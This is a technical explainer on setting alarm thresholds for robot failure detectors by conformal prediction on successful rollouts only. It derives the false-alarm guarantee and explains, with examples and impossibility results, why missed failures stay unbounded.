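# Calibrating Robot Failure Detectors on Successful Rollouts Only, and What Stays Unguaranteed

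## What a failure detector decides and the two ways it can be wrong

A robot failure detector is a program that runs alongside the software controlling a robot and raises an alarm when the current attempt at a task seems to be going wrong. The alarm gives the robot a chance to stop, back up or hand over to a person before it breaks something or hurts somebody. Engineers usually set the detector's sensitivity using only successful attempts. This limits how often the detector interrupts good work, but it doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

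### Policies, rollouts and failure scores

The controlling software is a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Engineers mostly build such policies by imitation learning, in which people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot, and the network learns to reproduce what they did in similar situations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that starts from a network already trained on images and text, then learns from robot data covering many tasks so that it can follow written instructions. VLAs are not yet dependable. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) reports success rates as high as 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones.

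A rollout is one attempt by the robot at one task, ending when it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The policy typically predicts a short sequence of movements (an action chunk), carries out the first few, then takes in a new image and predicts again. In each cycle, the detector computes a failure score, which is higher when the situation looks more suspicious.

Designers have computed the score from quite different inputs. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, compare the overlapping parts of consecutive action chunks, assuming that a policy that keeps changing its plan is probably in trouble. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, get their most consistent results from a model of the robot's observations in successful demonstrations, which gives high scores to unfamiliar observations. Gu and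 colleagues train a network of one or two layers to compute a score from the activations of the VLA's last hidden layer. All of these methods rely on the empirical assumption that the measured quantity rises when the robot is failing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which restates the method of Agia and colleagues, presents the link between inconsistent actions and later failure as a hypothesis.

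The detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold, which may be constant or may vary over the rollout to follow the score's normal rise and fall. A single crossing at any step triggers an alarm, so a rollout of several hundred steps has several hundred chances to trigger one. Any useful guarantee about alarms therefore has to hold for the whole rollout at once, which is harder than holding at each step separately.

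### Counting the errors

Each rollout either raises an alarm or does not, and would either fail or succeed if nobody intervened. Four counts cover the possibilities.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Rollout fails** | caught failures (C) | misses (M) |
| **Rollout succeeds** | false alarms (A) | quiet successes (Q) |

The false-alarm rate, which papers call the false-positive rate, is A / (A + Q), the share of successful rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm. The miss rate is M / (C + M), the share of failed rollouts with no alarm. Papers usually report one minus the miss rate, called the true-positive rate. The failure rate, also called the base rate or prevalence, is (C + M) / (A + Q + C + M), the share of all rollouts that fail. It describes the policy, not the detector. Precision is C / (C + A), the share of alarms raised in rollouts that fail.

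The false-alarm rate uses only the bottom row of the table, and the miss rate uses only the top row. Someone could therefore measure the false-alarm rate very accurately without ever seeing the robot fail. Precision uses both rows, so a detector with fixed false-alarm and miss rates has lower precision on a robot that fails less often.

Many papers condense the table into balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. This makes detectors easy to rank but hides how often a detector makes each type of error. A balanced accuracy of 75% could mean 5% false alarms and 45% misses, or 45% false alarms and 5% misses, and the difference matters a lot when a robot works near a person's hands.

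The table also doesn't show when an alarm sounded, so an alarm after the cup has hit the floor counts as a caught failure, though it prevented nothing. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore annotates the failure onset, the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone would need to step in. The early miss rate is the share of failed rollouts with no alarm by the onset, so it can never be lower than the plain miss rate.

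Papers differ in which alarms they count as detections. Suppose an arm drops a cup at step 120, and the score is above the threshold only at step 90. Agia and colleagues would count a detection because they accept an alarm at any step of a failed rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues would also count one because the alarm came before the onset of failure. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) would count a miss because it requires the score to exceed the threshold at or after the onset. If the score crossed the threshold only at step 150, the surgical rule would give a detection and the rule of Podolinsky and colleagues would give a miss. The onset is also a human judgement. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, place it at the first step where the robot no longer makes meaningful progress, and two annotators watching a hesitant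 arm might well disagree about when that is.

### What conformal prediction promises

Most recent detectors set their threshold by conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank past scores and assume nothing about the shape of their distribution. Suppose engineers have recorded the scores of a batch of successful rollouts, and one more successful rollout is about to happen under the same conditions. Because nothing distinguishes the new rollout from the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the engineers put the threshold near the top of the old scores, they can count the places in the ranking above it to work out how likely the new score is to exceed it.

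The calibration guarantee assumes that rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. This holds when they all come independently from the same conditions. The steps inside one rollout are not exchangeable, because the arm's position depends on where it was a moment ago. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) handles this by reducing each rollout to a single number, the highest value of a smoothed score, so that only whole rollouts need to be exchangeable. The paper also lists reasons why whole rollouts can stop being exchangeable after deployment: the surroundings change, operators behave differently, hardware wears and sensors drift.

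Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only successful rollouts. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits its guarantee to successful rollouts under the calibration conditions and leaves performance elsewhere to be determined by experiment. Gu and colleagues write that when a score leaves the calibrated band, one can declare a failure with a "nominal confidence" of one minus the chosen error level. At a 5% error level, that confidence is 95%, which is the share of successful rollouts that stay below the threshold. The chance that a given alarm is right is the precision, which also depends on the failure rate and the miss rate.

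### Why the calibration data are successes

A calibration set is a collection of labelled rollouts that engineers keep out of training and use to set the detector's threshold. Sometimes the two sets overlap. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rollouts for training and calibration, and notes that its guarantee therefore does not hold rigorously. In success-only calibration, the calibration set contains no failures.

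Successful runs are plentiful because engineers test a policy before deployment on cases where they expect it to work. Failures are harder to collect because provoking them would endanger the robot and its surroundings, as Römer and colleagues point out. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, likewise call collecting failures costly and potentially unsafe. Failures also vary, even within one task. Xu and colleagues show six ways in which one policy failed to put a square on a peg: the square slipped from the gripper early or late, ended up tilted on the peg in three different ways, or was never picked up. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, consider it infeasible to list every possible failure in an open-world setting.

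The variety of failures matters more for training a detector than for calibrating it. A classifier trained on six kinds of failure may well miss a seventh. But estimating a miss rate requires a sample of failures in roughly the proportions in which they occur, not a catalogue of every kind. The cost and danger of collecting failures do affect calibration, as does their scarcity, which gets worse as the policy improves.

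The scarcity of failures is less visible in research than it would be in a product. Ma and colleagues ran three VLAs 500 times each on a simulated benchmark, with success rates of 81.4%, 61.4% and 53.8%, or 93, 193 and 231 failures. Gu and colleagues left out a task of picking up a Coke can because the policy succeeded 98% of the time, and Xu and colleagues left out a lifting task because their policies never failed at it. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing detectors, but they remove the tasks on which the robots are closest to being ready for sale.

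In 2024 Agia and colleagues introduced STAC, the action-consistency detector described above, and set its constant threshold from a small set of successful validation rollouts. They proved that the probability of an alarm at any point in a new successful rollout stays below a level the user picks. In 2025 Xu and colleagues introduced FAIL-Detect, which learns its score from successful demonstrations and lets the threshold vary over the rollout. Römer and colleagues introduced FIPER the same year. It raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also highly uncertain, and it needed 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Römer and colleagues say that their guarantee covers recognising successes, not failures, and that a matching guarantee for failures would need the failure data they had chosen to do without.

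Detectors from 2026 have largely followed this pattern. The surgical-robot detector calibrates on 19 successful rollouts per task at a 5% level, and Robot-WATCHDOG calibrates on held-out expert demonstrations. The bimanual detector calibrates on normal runs, without access to failures.

### Training on failures and calibrating on them

"Without failure data" can refer to training, which determines how the score responds to the robot's behavior, or to calibration, which sets the threshold and therefore determines which error rates can be guaranteed. A detector may use failures in one stage but not the other.

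Gu and colleagues train their detector, SAFE, to give higher scores to failed rollouts and lower scores to successful ones, but they set its threshold from successful rollouts alone. On a real arm, they collected 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, or 390 in all. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE and keeps the same approach to training and calibration. Ma and colleagues train with more detailed human labels, which mark the individual steps of selected rollouts that are failures, and still calibrate on successes.

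| Detector | What the score learns from | What sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| STAC (Agia and colleagues) | nothing; computed from the policy's sampled actions | successes |
| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | successes | successes |
| FIPER (Römer and colleagues) | successes | successes |
| SAFE (Gu and colleagues) | successes and failures | successes |
| *SAFECAST* | successes and failures | successes |
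| FailureSpot (Ma and colleagues) | successes and failures, with some step-by-step labels | successes |
| VLA-TuG (Podolinsky and colleagues) | successes and failures | successes and failures |

Training on failures may well lower the miss rate, since the score has had examples to learn from, but measuring that rate requires holding back some failed rollouts and counting how many raise an alarm. SAFE has the same guarantee as FAIL-Detect, that at most a chosen share of successes will trigger an alarm. A shortage of failures can't fully explain why the guarantee leaves out misses, since 390 real failures were available. Part of the reason seems to be that later papers reused earlier methods, as Gu and colleagues took their threshold method from Xu and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues took theirs from SAFE. VLA-TuG is the exception in the table. Podolinsky and colleagues object that existing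 guarantees often cover only false alarms, although a miss is arguably the more important error where one failure could injure a person, and they calibrate against both.

### A running example

A hypothetical robot arm performs one task and fails 2% of the time without intervention, the same rate as on the Coke-can task that Gu and colleagues set aside. Its engineers have 99 successful calibration rollouts and no failed ones. They set the threshold to aim for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, then run the arm for 1,000 rollouts under unchanged conditions. So that every outcome can be counted, each rollout runs to its end even if an alarm sounds.

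On average, 980 of the rollouts succeed and 20 fail. If the false-alarm rate is at its limit, the engineers should expect 49 false alarms, which is 5% of 980.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rollout fails** | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 | 20 |
| **Rollout succeeds** | about 49 | about 931 | 980 |

These are expected values, and a real run would vary around them. The number of failures would usually be between 11 and 29. The ranges in the top row, however, do not come from chance, so more rollouts would not narrow them. The 99 calibration rollouts contain no information about how high the score goes when the arm fails, so the detector could catch all 20 failures or miss all of them.

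## Setting the alarm threshold from successful rollouts

The engineers in the running example want at most 5% of future successes to trigger an alarm (a false-alarm rate of α = 0.05), and they have recordings of n = 99 successful rollouts. The standard conformal procedure uses one number from each recording, its highest failure score.

1. Run the detector over each successful rollout and note its highest score at any step.
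2. Sort these n maxima from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th smallest maximum as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a score in a new rollout exceeds it.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the formula gives k = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 maxima, so four calibration rollouts lie above it.

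### Why the bound holds

Adding the highest score of a new successful rollout to the 99 old ones gives 100 values. Suppose for now that no two are equal. If the rollouts are exchangeable, the new value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 95th smallest old value exactly when it ranks in the top five, which has probability 5/100.

The general case works the same way. The new value exceeds the k-th smallest old value exactly when it takes one of the places from k + 1 to n + 1, so

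P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only lower the probability of an alarm, since the detector raises one only when a score is strictly above the threshold.

The "+ 1" counts the new rollout along with the old ones, which matters in small samples. With 20 successes, leaving it out gives 95% of 20, so the threshold would be the 19th smallest maximum. A new success exceeds that threshold with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. With the "+ 1", the formula gives k = 20, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%.

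Using each rollout's maximum score extends the bound to the whole rollout, because a rollout triggers no alarm exactly when its highest score stays at or below the threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each step, at the level that 95% of calibration successes stay below at that step, does not bound the false alarm rate for the whole rollout at 5%. Each step has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and these chances accumulate. If the scores at different steps were unrelated, 92% of successful rollouts would trigger at least one false alarm in 50 steps. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually closely related, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still exceed 5%.

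Römer and colleagues tried such step-by-step thresholds in FIPER, alongside a constant threshold and a time-varying one built to cover the whole rollout. They note that their proof does not apply to the step-by-step thresholds, but these gave the best combination of accuracy and early warning, and the headline results use them. With them, FIPER raised alarms in 35% of successful test rollouts, compared with 13% for the constant threshold and 16% for the time-varying one that the proof covers. All three rates exceed the targets of 1% to 10%, probably because most of the test rollouts took place in deliberately altered scenes, where no guarantee applied.

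### Thresholds that follow the score over time

A threshold can vary over the rollout and keep the guarantee if its shape comes from separate data. Xu et al. and Römer et al. both adapt a statistical method for whole curves. The method first splits the successful rollouts into two groups, A and B.

Group A supplies the shape. Averaging its scores at each step gives a mean curve, μ(t). It can also supply a modulation function, s(t), which is larger at steps where the threshold should leave more room above the mean. Group B supplies the height. For each rollout in group B, the engineers compute its largest scaled deviation above the mean,

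D = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).

They sort these deviations, take the k-th smallest as h, and set the threshold at step t to μ(t) + h·s(t). A new successful rollout crosses this threshold at some step exactly when its D exceeds h. Because they chose μ and s without using group B, the rollouts in group B and the new one remain exchangeable, and the ranking argument applies to D just as it did to the maximum score. The n in the formula is now the size of group B alone.

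In their appendix, Xu and colleagues define the deviation with the opposite sign, as the mean minus the score. This is probably a misprint, since the main text describes a band meant to catch high scores. The reversed deviation measures how far a score dips below the mean, so it is unsuitable for setting an upper limit. Failure scores often spike sharply upward but dip only slightly, so a threshold built from the dips would be too low and successful rollouts would cross it too often. Römer and colleagues take the absolute value of the deviation, which counts both dips and spikes. This keeps the bound but can set the threshold higher than necessary.

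In most of their hardware tests, Xu and colleagues used a constant modulation function, which makes the threshold the mean curve moved up by a fixed amount. Whether a time-varying threshold catches more failures than a constant one seems to depend on the score. FIPER caught 72% of failures with a time-varying threshold and 59% with a constant one. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, the wrist-camera detector caught fewer failures with a time-varying threshold (87.5%) than with a constant one (95.6%).

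### How many successes the procedure needs

The k-th smallest of n values exists only if k ≤ n, which requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or equivalently (n + 1)α ≥ 1. The engineers therefore need at least 19 successes at α = 5% and at least 99 at α = 1%. With fewer, the formula gives k = n + 1, and only an infinite threshold satisfies the bound, so the detector would never raise an alarm.

An engineer with too few successes for a 5% guarantee can still get a valid but weaker one by using the largest calibration value as the threshold. A new success exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 7.7% for 12 rollouts and 5.3% for 18.

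The surgical-robot study used 19 successful rollouts, the minimum for α = 5%, so its threshold for each task and camera is the largest of 19 maxima. Xu and colleagues also aimed for 5%. In simulation, where rollouts are easy to collect, they set the width of the band from at least 70 successes and in some cases nearly 700. On the real robot, they had between 12 and 23, depending on the task and conditions, and only the configurations with 23 reached the minimum.

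Even 23 successful rollouts can miss a 5% target if the quantile's rank is rounded incorrectly. Xu and colleagues describe the width as the 95% quantile of the deviations. Taken literally, this is the 22nd smallest of 23, which a new success exceeds with probability 2/24, or 8.3%. The correct rank is the 23rd, which a new success exceeds with probability 1/24, or 4.2%. They also found that varying α between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robot, which they attribute to the small number of rollouts leaving the calibration quantile unchanged at small α. With 12 successes, for instance, every target below 7.7% gives the same threshold, the largest value available.

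Römer and colleagues had only ten successes for each real task, too few to support most of the targets they averaged their results over. With ten rollouts, their formula for a constant threshold gives a finite value only at the 10% target, because at 9%, 11 × 0.09 falls just short of the required 1. The smaller samples are understandable when each rollout takes up a robot and a person's time, but the percentages attached to them shouldn't be read as guarantees.

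### The rate that one threshold delivers

The 5% bound applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over which successes end up in the calibration set and what happens in the next rollout. A deployed robot has only one calibration set, and the threshold fixed from it gives a particular false-alarm rate. That rate may be above or below 5%, and the engineers don't know which.

The distribution of this realised rate is known exactly if the rollouts are independent and the scores continuous. We can replace each maximum with the share of all possible successes that score below it. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the score measures, and the realised false-alarm rate is one minus the k-th smallest share. The k-th smallest of n shares falls near u when k − 1 of the others lie below u and n − k lie above it, so its density at u is proportional to u^(k−1) × (1 − u)^(n−k).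 The k-th smallest share therefore follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Subtracting it from one swaps the parameters, so the realised false-alarm rate follows Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

With 19 successes, the calculation is simpler because the threshold is the largest of the 19 maximum scores. The realised false-alarm rate exceeds x only if all 19 maxima fall in the lowest-scoring share 1 − x of successes. The probability of this is (1 − x)^19, so the rate has a 5% chance of exceeding 14.6%.

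| Successes (n) | Rank used (k) | Mean false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% | Rate exceeded with 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 5% | 4.8 points | 38% | 14.6% |
| 99 | 95 | 5% | 2.2 points | 44% | 9.0% |
| 999 | 950 | 5% | 0.7 points | 48% | 6.2% |

More successes make the realised rate less variable, but it still exceeds 5% almost half the time because the procedure aims for an average of 5%. The 49 false alarms expected in the running example are also an average over calibration sets. With an unlucky set, the engineers could have installed a threshold with 88 expected false alarms, and they could not have detected this from the calibration data.

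Engineers who want more confidence in the particular threshold they install can choose a higher rank. If they have 99 successes and use the 98th smallest maximum instead of the 95th, the realised false-alarm rate follows Beta(2, 98). The chance that it exceeds 5% falls to about 4%, and the average false-alarm rate drops to 2%. However, the threshold is higher, so the detector catches the same number of failures or fewer.

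A short test can't measure the realised false-alarm rate precisely either. In the surgical-robot study, the wrist-camera detector raised no false alarms in three tasks and two in the fourth, with 20 successful test rollouts per task. The 10% rate in the fourth task is only weak evidence of a poor threshold, because a detector with a true rate of exactly 5% would raise two or more false alarms in 20 successes about a quarter of the time.

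### Requiring two scores to agree

FIPER raises an alarm only when its observation score and its action score exceed their thresholds at the same step. Römer and colleagues show that if each threshold has a false-alarm bound of α, the combined rule has the same bound. Every successful rollout that triggers the combined alarm also has an action score above its threshold, which happens in at most a share α of successful rollouts on average. This argument works however closely the two scores are related.

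The same reasoning applies to failures. With the thresholds fixed, the combined rule catches a failure only if each score would catch it alone, so it can miss failures that one score would have caught. Its miss rate is therefore at least as high as the higher of the two scores' miss rates.

The rule for combining alarms can have a large effect. The surgical-robot study calibrated its two cameras separately, and the wrist camera caught 95.6% of failures while the fixed camera caught 46.2%. Requiring both to raise an alarm lowered the detection rate to 45.6% but removed the wrist camera's two false alarms. Accepting an alarm from either camera raised the rate to 96.2%, with the same two false alarms. The fixed camera had a poor view of many failures, so requiring its agreement meant missing many that the wrist camera caught.

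An either-score rule has a weaker guarantee, because the two scores' false-alarm rates can add up to 2α. Engineers can restore the original bound by allowing each score a rate of α/2, but at α = 5% each threshold then needs at least 39 successes instead of 19. In FIPER's tests with the time-varying threshold from two groups, the either-score rule caught 98% of failures but raised alarms in 82% of successes. The agreement rule caught 72% of failures and raised alarms in 16% of successes. Römer and colleagues suggest the either-score rule where failures could endanger people or damage expensive items, but operators may soon switch off a robot that stops in four out of five attempts that would have succeeded.

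The agreement rule often produces fewer false alarms than its bound allows, which leaves room to lower the thresholds and catch some of the missed failures. Engineers could divide each score by a reference value fixed on separate data, take the smaller of the two results at each step, and calibrate a threshold on the maximum of that number over each successful rollout. The combined score exceeds a threshold only when both scaled scores do, so the rule still requires agreement, but engineers can set its false-alarm rate directly. The miss rate could fall, though they can't tell by how much from successful rollouts alone.

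A filter that can only cancel alarms also preserves any false-alarm bound that already held. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes such a filter in FIDeL, a detector that compares camera images with stored demonstrations. When an image looks abnormal, a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, judges whether the abnormality matters for the task. For example, a fly landing on the table is abnormal but harmless. In the paper's soldering task, the filter removed many false alarms and added a small number of misses.

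### When the bound stops applying

The ranking argument requires the new rollout to come from the same source as the calibration rollouts. FIDeL doesn't meet this requirement, because it calibrates on expert demonstrations. Its threshold limits alarms on further expert demonstrations, but the detector runs on a policy that may move differently. In the surgical-robot study, the median of the highest scores was 2.2% to 8.4% lower in the policy's successes than in expert demonstrations, depending on the task and camera. Calibrating on the demonstrations would probably have kept false alarms within the limit in that case, but it would have set the thresholds higher than the policy needed. Another policy's successes could score higher than the demonstrations.

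Retraining the policy has a similar effect. The new policy may move faster, hesitate in different places or produce different internal activations, and each of these can shift the scores even if the detector hasn't changed. Engineers should collect new successful rollouts after every update. They should also choose the score and its settings before looking at the calibration set. If they try ten versions and keep the one that looks best on those 99 rollouts, the choice of score depends on those rollouts but not on the next one, so the ranking argument no longer holds exactly.

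The false-alarm bound can fail badly on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues tested detectors on tasks absent from the calibration data. Among the runs in which calibration had certified a threshold, the baseline detectors met their false-alarm target on the new tasks in at most 21%. Their own detector, VLA-TuG, met it in 40% to 86%. No theorem covers those runs, and since even VLA-TuG's certified thresholds missed the target at least 14% of the time, certification is weak evidence that a detector will meet its target on any particular new task.

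The effects of scene changes within a familiar task are harder to predict. Xu and colleagues moved a camera up by 10 cm in the middle of simulated rollouts, and thresholds calibrated only on undisturbed successes still worked well. On the real robot, they started a towel-folding task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In another task, they gave the robot a green towel to wipe up a spill, though its training data contained only white and grey towels. In these real-robot tests, the thresholds from familiar conditions often flagged most rollouts, and for some scores almost every successful rollout triggered an alarm.

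Xu and colleagues suggest that the policies on the real robot were more sensitive to the changes. Even when the robot completed the task, it was often slow or jerky and scored higher than in familiar conditions. They add that some of these successes should perhaps count as failures, in which case some of the alarms were not mistakes. Still, the 5% figure would have been useless to anyone relying on it under those conditions.

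Their remedy is a setting-dependent threshold, calibrated on successes from the same conditions in which the robot will work. This makes the new successes exchangeable with the calibration data again, but it has drawbacks. Successes in difficult conditions score higher, so the threshold tends to rise and the detector may miss some failures. Somebody also has to notice that the conditions have changed before the robot starts work, and the engineers need enough successes from each new setting. Xu and colleagues had 13 or 14 for the width of the band in the unfamiliar settings, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% guarantee. One of their policies succeeded in 52% of its attempts with the green towel. At that rate, collecting 19 successes would take about 37 rollouts, including about 18 failures.

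## Why successful rollouts cannot bound missed failures

No number of successful rollouts can bound the miss rate. Most of the proof applies to any method of computing a threshold from successes, conformal or not.

### Three arms with the same successes

Three hypothetical robot arms succeed in exactly the same way but fail differently, each in 2% of rollouts. The dropping arm lets go of its object, and its failure score jumps far above any score seen in a success. The mis-sorting arm places its object neatly in the wrong bin, and its scores have the same distribution as in its successes. The stalling arm freezes in a familiar pose before the difficult part of the task. Successful rollouts reach their highest scores during that part, so the stalling arm's scores stay below the maximum of every success.

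The engineers record 99 successes on each arm and set that arm's threshold to the 95th smallest maximum. The three calibration sets have the same distribution, so the three thresholds do too. If each arm then fails 20 times in 1,000 rollouts, the detector catches all 20 failures on the dropping arm, about one on the mis-sorting arm, and none on the stalling arm.

To put this generally, let T be the threshold and S the highest score in a new rollout. T is computed from successes, so its distribution doesn't depend on how failures score. If failures have the same distribution of S as successes, then

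expected miss rate = P(S ≤ T) = 1 − P(false alarm) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds for any rule that keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below α. If failures score below every success, the conformal threshold T misses every failure, because T is the maximum score of one of the successful rollouts. For a threshold that varies over the rollout, the same argument applies with S replaced by the largest scaled deviation from the mean curve.

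A detector that ignores the robot and raises an alarm in a random 5% of rollouts would miss 95% of failures, whatever they looked like. No detector with a 5% false-alarm limit can guarantee a lower miss rate without assuming something about failures. The conformal threshold can't guarantee even the 95% rate, because in the worst case it misses every failure.

Calibrating on more successes wouldn't help the detector catch the mis-sorting arm's failures. With a million successes, the threshold would be very close to the score that 5% of successes exceed, and the detector would still miss about 95% of those failures.

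An upper limit on the miss rate that is computed only from successes and valid for every kind of failure is almost always useless. Suppose a formula returned such a limit, correct for at least 95% of calibration sets however the robot failed. The stalling arm's miss rate is 100%, so the formula would have to return 100% for at least 95% of that arm's calibration sets. The dropping arm's calibration sets have the same distribution, so the formula would return 100% just as often there, even though the detector misses none of that arm's failures.

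### Validity and power

In statistical terms, the detector tests the hypothesis that a rollout is a success. A test is valid if it rarely rejects a true hypothesis. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false one, which here is one minus the miss rate. Power therefore depends on how the detector behaves on failed rollouts, and a calibration set of successes contains no information about that.

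Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this kind of test for data in general. With high scores counting as suspicious, their conformal p-value for a new rollout is

p = (1 + number of calibration maxima at or above the new maximum) / (n + 1).

Raising an alarm when p ≤ α gives the same decisions as the conformal threshold. With 99 calibration successes, a rollout whose score only two of them match or exceed has a p-value of 3% and raises an alarm at the 5% level. On average, at most 3% of successes get a p-value that low. A high p-value, such as 61%, isn't evidence that a rollout succeeded, because the mis-sorting arm's failures get high p-values as often as its successes do.

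Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that stay valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, instead of only on average, and derive a bound on the false-positive rate that holds at every threshold simultaneously. They further show that when conformal p-values for a batch of cases go through the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for handling many tests together, the expected share of normal cases among those flagged stays below a chosen level, whatever the outliers look like. This guarantee places no limit on missed failures, because a procedure that flags nothing also satisfies it.

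### What theory says about detecting the unfamiliar

Failure detectors trained only on successes are a type of out-of-distribution detector, which recognises inputs from a different source than the training data. Researchers looking for general guarantees for these detectors have mostly found impossibility results.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for any score, there are other sources of inputs that the score distinguishes from normal data no better than random guessing. A score reduces an input to one number, and many inputs share the same number. A different source can therefore produce the same distribution of scores as normal data while changing which inputs occur at each score. This holds even if the score uses the exact distribution of normal data, so a better model of successes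 would not remove the problem. A robot rollout contains hundreds of camera images, so many different rollouts can share a score.

Like the stalling arm's failures, unfamiliar inputs can score as more normal than familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues discuss image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles that assign higher probability densities to pictures of house numbers. A detector that flags low density then does worse than chance. They attribute this to estimation error, reasoning that an exact model would give house numbers zero density because nobody would expect to find them among the animals and vehicles.

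Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem remains even when the density is known exactly. Density depends on how the data are represented, because stretching a region spreads its points out and lowers the density there. They show that when the density is positive everywhere, some reversible change of representation can produce almost any ranking of the same points. Several robot failure detectors use density scores. Xu and colleagues, for instance, compute two from one fitted model, one for the robot's observations and one for the random noise to which the model maps them. The two scores can rank the same rollouts differently, so choosing between them involves an assumption about where failures will lie, which can't be tested with successful rollouts alone.

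*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that no algorithm can learn a good detector from normal data alone, however much it has, for every possible pair of normal and abnormal distributions. For many common types of classifier, this is impossible even when the two distributions never overlap. In ordinary classification, where the training data include examples of both kinds, limiting the classifier's complexity is normally enough to make learning possible. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

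Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the impossibility result for non-overlapping distributions. They show that it holds even with no restrictions on the classifier and no fixed limit on how much data the algorithm can collect. They also find conditions that make learning possible, such as a minimum distance between normal and abnormal inputs.

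Xu and colleagues motivate their detector by noting that imitation-learning data naturally consist of successes, which makes failed rollouts out-of-distribution. But this only means that the data contain no failures. A novelty score can detect failures only if they are also far from the data, and a failed rollout can differ from a successful one in a single detail.

### Failures that look normal

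A robot that confidently picks up the wrong object may well produce low scores throughout. The action score in FIPER measures how widely the policy's proposed movements scatter. Römer and colleagues designed it to stay low when the proposals form a few clear groups, so that it doesn't penalise a policy for having several good ways to do a task, such as grasping a cup from the side or from above. But a policy that heads decisively for the wrong cup also produces tightly grouped proposals. If the demonstrations included that cup, the observation score may stay low too.

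Putting an object in the wrong place can be similarly hard to detect. Suppose the demonstrations show a robot putting fruit in one box and vegetables in another. If the robot puts a tomato in the wrong box, every image may closely resemble one from a correct sort. The mistake is in the combination of object, box and instruction, so a score that compares images without checking that combination can easily miss it.

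Slow progress is hard to detect with a score that uses only recent observations. The learned scores of Xu and colleagues use only the two most recent observation steps, sometimes with the planned actions, to avoid overfitting to past data, so an arm that repeats the same failed approach could look normal at every step. FIDeL compares each image with the closest moment in the demonstrations, which lets it handle robots that work at different speeds. Rolland and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier detectors, but an arm frozen in a normal pose would keep matching the same moment in the demonstrations.

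A simple way to detect stalls is to use a rollout's duration as the score, since successful rollouts show how long the task normally takes. But the alarm comes late, and it misses failures that occur within the normal time. Agia and colleagues paired STAC with a vision-language model that looks for a lack of progress in the task, which action consistency alone can miss.

Some failures don't show up in the sensor data. If the gripper hides a small part from every camera and the robot has no touch sensor, a slip may produce the same recordings as a secure grasp. Zhang and colleagues prove that when two sources can produce the same inputs, no test separates them perfectly. A better score can't overcome this, but another sensor or camera angle might.

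A learned simulator can make a dangerous situation look normal. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after a given action. In one example, a simulated car must avoid two regions, but the training data never show it entering one of them. When the model simulates the car driving in, the car jumps to a safe place in the prediction. A detector that checks only the predicted state would get a familiar, safe scene as input. Seo and colleagues instead train several predictors and measure how much their predictions of each action's result differ. They calibrate the threshold without any out-of-distribution examples, so their guarantee covers only how often familiar transitions are classified as familiar.

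Novelty scores can also be high when nothing is wrong. In the experiments of Rolland and colleagues, harmless anomalies included a person walking in the background and some screws lying on the work surface. Engineers can mask parts of the image that don't matter for the task, which prevents alarms about passers-by but hides any failure visible only there. A disturbance near the robot can also be harmless. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a person pulled a towel out of place while the robot was folding it, and the robot could sometimes recover because the training data included some similar recoveries. Harmless novelty in the calibration successes raises the threshold, as difficult conditions do, so a moderately unusual failure may no longer trigger an alarm.

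### Assumptions that would give a bound

The impossibility argument assumes nothing about what failures look like. Engineers can bound missed failures by ruling out some possibilities, but they need a reason from outside the calibration set to do so.

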